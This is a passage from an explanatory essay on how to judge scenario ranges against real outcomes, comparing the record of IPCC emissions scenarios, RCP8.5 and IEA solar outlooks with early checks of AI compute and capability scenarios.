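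Growth was very uneven within those three decades. It averaged 0.6 per cent a year from 1992 to 1998, 2.6 per cent from 1999 to 2012 and 0.8 per cent from 2013 to 2018. Several researchers criticised the scenarios as too low during the fast period, and critics in slower periods called them too high. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that a few years of data don't justify narrowing a range, and that any single best guess soon becomes outdated. In the 1990s many studies used a medium-high scenario as their reference, while around 2010 the natural choice would have been RCP8.5. Most AI trends are based on fewer years of data than the fast period covers.

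Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) judged the scenarios more harshly in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*. They looked only at baseline scenarios, which leave out climate policy, and only at the years from 2005 to 2017. Emissions grew more slowly than in 83 per cent of the baselines collected for the IPCC's fifth assessment and 73 per cent of the newer ones. One of the writers, Roger Pielke Jr., is a prominent critic of how climate researchers use high scenarios, but these results don't really contradict the other paper's. Emissions ran near the middle of the ranges over three decades and near the bottom over the later, shorter period.

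### Right total, wrong parts

A tester can easily see when an outcome falls outside the envelope. It is harder to notice when one falls inside for the wrong reasons, because errors in the factors can cancel out. Burgess and colleagues looked for this by splitting emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × output per person × energy per unit of output × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

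They found that population had grown about as projected, but economic output per person had grown more slowly than in all the newer baselines, in every region. So a reader who saw only that emissions were inside the range wouldn't have known that one of the main factors was outside it.

The world total also hid regional errors. Pedersen and colleagues found that the scenarios of 1992 and 2000 had put emissions growth too low in poorer countries and too high in the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The two errors partly cancelled in the world total. They may share a cause, since Burgess and colleagues suggest that some of the regional errors in energy use arose because rich countries moved energy-intensive industry abroad. Such regional errors would matter a lot to a government deciding where to pay for clean power stations, though not to someone who needs only the world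 total.

The office-work example could go wrong in the same way. Suppose AI systems do 22 per cent of office work in 2030. That is within the range of 10 to 60 per cent, but it is close to the figures for both slow growth with wide adoption (25 per cent) and fast growth with limited adoption (20 per cent). In the second case, the share could rise sharply in 2031 if firms decide to use AI more widely. The tester therefore has to check capability growth and adoption separately.

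Checking factors also helps to decide whether a scenario can still come true after actual outcomes have fallen behind it. Burgess and colleagues calculate the growth needed to catch up. If output per person grows one percentage point a year more slowly than projected for 15 years, it then has to grow 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 points a year faster than projected to catch up over the next 20. They doubt this will happen, because of ageing populations, debt and likely further economic crises.

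The same calculation works for AI. Suppose training compute grows 3.5-fold a year for four years in one scenario, but in reality it grows only 2.5-fold in each of the first two. To catch up, it would have to grow 4.9-fold (3.5² ÷ 2.5) in each of the remaining two years.

### What happened to the highest pathway

In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, notes that its developers chose it to represent the high end of the baselines, around the 90th percentile. But many researchers treated it as the course the world was on. According to Burgess and colleagues, even major reports that avoided the phrase "business as usual", such as the 2018 U.S. National Climate Assessment, used it as their reference scenario.

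In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published in April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the design of the next set, which has seven scenarios. They call the old top level implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. In the highest new scenario, governments roll back their climate policies, and emissions are meant to be as high as is plausible. In *The Retreat Continues*, Pielke (2026) reports that the final version, released in July, is lower than the April draft and has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5.

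People disagree about whether RCP8.5 became implausible or always was. Two energy researchers argued in 2017 that there might not be enough recoverable coal for it to happen. Hausfather and colleagues accept that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, but they think a doubling was. The answer affects how much credit anyone can claim for progress. The new medium scenario has 1.7°C less warming in 2100 than RCP8.5, but about 0.7°C less than the average of the old baselines, which Hausfather and colleagues consider a fairer starting point.

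RCP8.5's outcome for 2100 can't be tested yet, so Van Vuuren and colleagues judged the scenario by its early years and by what has changed since. They judged the bottom of the range in a similar way, where many of the old low pathways no longer match emissions in the 2020s. They also acknowledge that the future might fall outside the new range.

Narrowing the range for emissions doesn't narrow the range for warming by as much. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that even if the world follows the new medium scenario exactly, the middle 90 per cent of outcomes runs from 2.1 to 3.7°C of warming. The range is this wide because scientists don't know precisely how strongly the climate will respond. Similarly, narrowing the range for training compute doesn't narrow the range for AI capability by as much.

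### Solar power in the official outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* with several scenarios. Its record on solar power is far worse than the emissions record. According to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), the editions from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015. It added 50, ten times the top of that range. Unearthed belongs to the campaign group Greenpeace, but with a tenfold gap there is little doubt that the projections were too low. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) finds that even the IEA's most progressive scenarios greatly underestimated solar growth.

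*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra that overlays successive editions of one of the IEA's main scenarios. Each edition starts from the latest figure for annual installations and then keeps installations roughly flat. The IEA therefore corrected the level every year but not the trend, so the next edition was too low again. Because these misses repeat the same mistake, a tester shouldn't count them as independent.

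Having a high scenario didn't help much either. In November 2020 the IEA published an "accelerated case" for wind and solar power alongside its main forecast. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that by the following spring the IEA's new main forecast was higher than the accelerated case.

Researchers did fairly well on total emissions, but others did very badly on solar power. One reason for the difference is that fossil fuels supplied about 82 per cent of the world's energy throughout the period that Pedersen and colleagues studied, and the huge stock of existing power stations, cars and factories changes slowly, whereas solar power was a small industry that could multiply within a few years. Training compute and AI revenue look more like solar power in this respect, so the fairly good record on emissions may be the wrong precedent for AI.

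### AI scenarios after their first years

AI scenario sets are too young for a full test, but their early years already contain some checkable figures. The Centre for Future Generations projected the largest training run completed in each year. It started from 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 and gave each of its five scenarios a growth rate and a rate at which growth slows. If the slowdown multiplies the growth factor every year from 2026, the projections work out like this:

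| Scenario | Growth in 2025 | Slowdown rate | Largest run, 2025 | Largest run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5-fold | 0.7 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Big AI | 3-fold | 0.8 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Diplomacy | 3.25-fold | 0.85 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Arms Race | 3.25-fold | 0.875 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Take-off | 3.5-fold | 0.9 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 5.1 × 10²⁷ |

The fivefold annual growth reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is faster than all five scenarios. From the same starting point, it would give 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 2025 and 1.15 × 10²⁸ in 2026, above the whole envelope in both years. These figures extrapolate a trend rather than measure any particular run, so they don't prove that actual values fell outside the envelope. But they do show that even the Centre's top scenario assumes a slowdown. The Centre notes that its rates are consistent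 with the 3.4-fold growth that *AI 2027* projects for the leading AI company, so agreement between the two projects is not independent support for either.

Outsiders can test only the top of this envelope. A credible estimate above the top would show that the range was too low. If every published estimate fell below the bottom, the range could still be right, because the Centre counts models that developers never release, and developers often keep their training compute secret.

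The starting date is another weak point. The Centre assigned its baseline, xAI's Grok 3, to 2024, although xAI released it in February 2025. Assigning it to 2025 would lower every later projection, and would lower those for 2025 by a factor of at least 2.5. The highest and lowest scenarios for 2025 differ by a factor of only 1.4, so the baseline's date affects the first year's projections more than the choice between a plateau and a take-off does.

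The Centre's projections for RE-Bench have a more serious problem. In its fastest scenario, the best score reaches 1.21 by the end of 2025. That was also the median prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting website, so forecasters thought the score was about as likely to land above the top of the Centre's envelope as below it. The Centre intended its figures as illustrations, and they are not a range that covers most of what could happen.

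The stories themselves contain claims tied to specific dates. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of the Centre's scenarios. In Plateau, the largest public models use more than 100 times the compute of GPT-4 by the middle of 2026. That is about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, a level that the Centre's own projection for the same scenario reaches only at the end of that year. Other claims can't be scored, such as the claim that coding agents will become as routine in software teams as version-control tools once were.

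In the Plateau scenario, a shortage of investment and data is stopping companies from training larger models by late 2026. The investment part looks wrong so far, given Epoch AI's estimates of the growth in Anthropic's spending. Because at most one of the set's five scenarios can come true, an error in Plateau doesn't mean the set has failed. The set would fail if events ruled out all five.

The early years also provide little evidence about which scenario is closest, because the Centre gave several of its scenarios the same opening and had them diverge at a later event. A correct claim in a shared opening supports all of those scenarios equally and should count as one success.

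METR's task-length figure of 12 hours for February 2026 was higher than even the fastest of the OECD scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues would have predicted. The first doubling in that scenario takes seven months, so after six months GPT-5's 217 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate would have become only 217 × 2^(6/7) ≈ 393 minutes, or about six and a half hours. The scenario wouldn't have reached 12 hours until about July.

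This comparison has limits. Hobbs and colleagues wrote their rules for an 80 per cent success rate, estimates for individual models are imprecise, and one high figure doesn't establish a new trend. Their scenarios are also for 2030, and slower progress later could bring the total back into their range. Still, the outcome was above the whole envelope in the month of publication, which suggests that they should have allowed for a faster start.

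The probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave to slow, moderate and rapid progress can't be tested until the end of 2030. Even then, nobody will be able to tell from one result whether 23 per cent was the right probability for rapid progress. A tester would need many separate questions to check whether events given a probability of about 20 per cent happen about a fifth of the time.

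### Why ranges fail in similar ways

Several of these ranges were too narrow because their writers put the expected future at one end. The highest emissions scenario of 1990 was the world without climate policy, and the highest RE-Bench score matched the forecasters' median. Scenario writers can guard against this by asking forecasters for their median before choosing scenarios, then placing at least one scenario well above it and another well below.

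Anchoring on the present is harder to avoid, because writers can see today's obstacles but not how they will be solved. The Centre lists good reasons for compute growth to slow, including shortages of power, chips and data. Solar power also faced real obstacles but kept growing. Writers could include one scenario in which the obstacle they consider hardest turns out to be easy to overcome, and see how much the range of outcomes changes.

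Factors that reinforce each other can make anchoring worse. Hausfather and colleagues describe how subsidies in Germany and Japan increased solar panel installations, which helped cut costs, and how enormous Chinese investment later cut them further. Anyone who treats policy, cost and installations as separate factors, each with a cautious high level, will miss what happens when they reinforce each other. The simulated conflict set similarly missed the three simultaneous wars of 2025.

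Revising a set after the fact makes its record look better than it was. The British government replaced its 2023 scenarios for 2030 with a new set in 2026, and the Centre added a new ending after Chinese developers released strong open models. Such updates help readers who need current advice, but a tester should keep every edition and compare ranges made equally far ahead, because a range for 2030 published in 2029 ought to be better than one published in 2023. Publication delays can also obscure how far ahead a range was made. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that by the time the previous climate scenarios had been run through the climate models, the projected years from 2015 to 2020 were already over.

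### The reply that scenarios are not predictions

Scenario writers often answer criticism of their record by saying they never made a prediction. The IEA says this about its main scenario, which is meant to show where existing policies lead. The Centre calls its scenarios "not predictive" and values the comparison between them more than any single figure. Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* makes the same point about the new emissions pathways.

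The reply is correct about a single scenario. Showing that AI kept improving doesn't refute Plateau, nor does showing that coal use levelled off refute RCP8.5. The reply also applies to scenarios meant to test a plan. A city that builds its flood barriers for an extreme case hasn't made a mistake if that case never comes. Burgess and colleagues accept that researchers may sometimes use deliberately extreme scenarios, and say people should judge these differently from scenarios meant to inform projections.

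Making a claim conditional, as in "if policies stay as they are, solar installations will stay flat", only partly protects it from being proved wrong. If governments later change their policies, the condition fails and the claim can't be tested. To use this defence for 2015, the IEA would have to show that policies adopted after each outlook account for most of the 45 gigawatts the outlook missed. Even if it could, a scenario whose condition fails every time is of little use to a power company that needs to know how much solar capacity to expect.

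The emissions baselines are harder to defend. They assume no climate policy, and governments did adopt some, but Burgess and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the baselines and actual emissions to slower economic growth than projected. The no-policy assumption doesn't cover that error, so the growth projections were wrong, whatever the publisher calls them.

The reply also doesn't protect a claim about the whole range from being checked against what happens. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give their scenarios probabilities, but they define a plausible trajectory as one with a non-negligible likelihood and say that the set should cover the plausible range. Together, these statements imply that emissions above the highest scenario are very unlikely, which is a prediction people will eventually be able to check. Anyone who uses the ends of an AI scenario set to tell a government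 how much unemployment to prepare for is also making a checkable prediction.

Publishers can settle most of this in advance by printing a sentence next to each range, such as "we expect the real figure to fall in this range nine times out of ten" or "these are illustrations, and the real figure may well fall outside".
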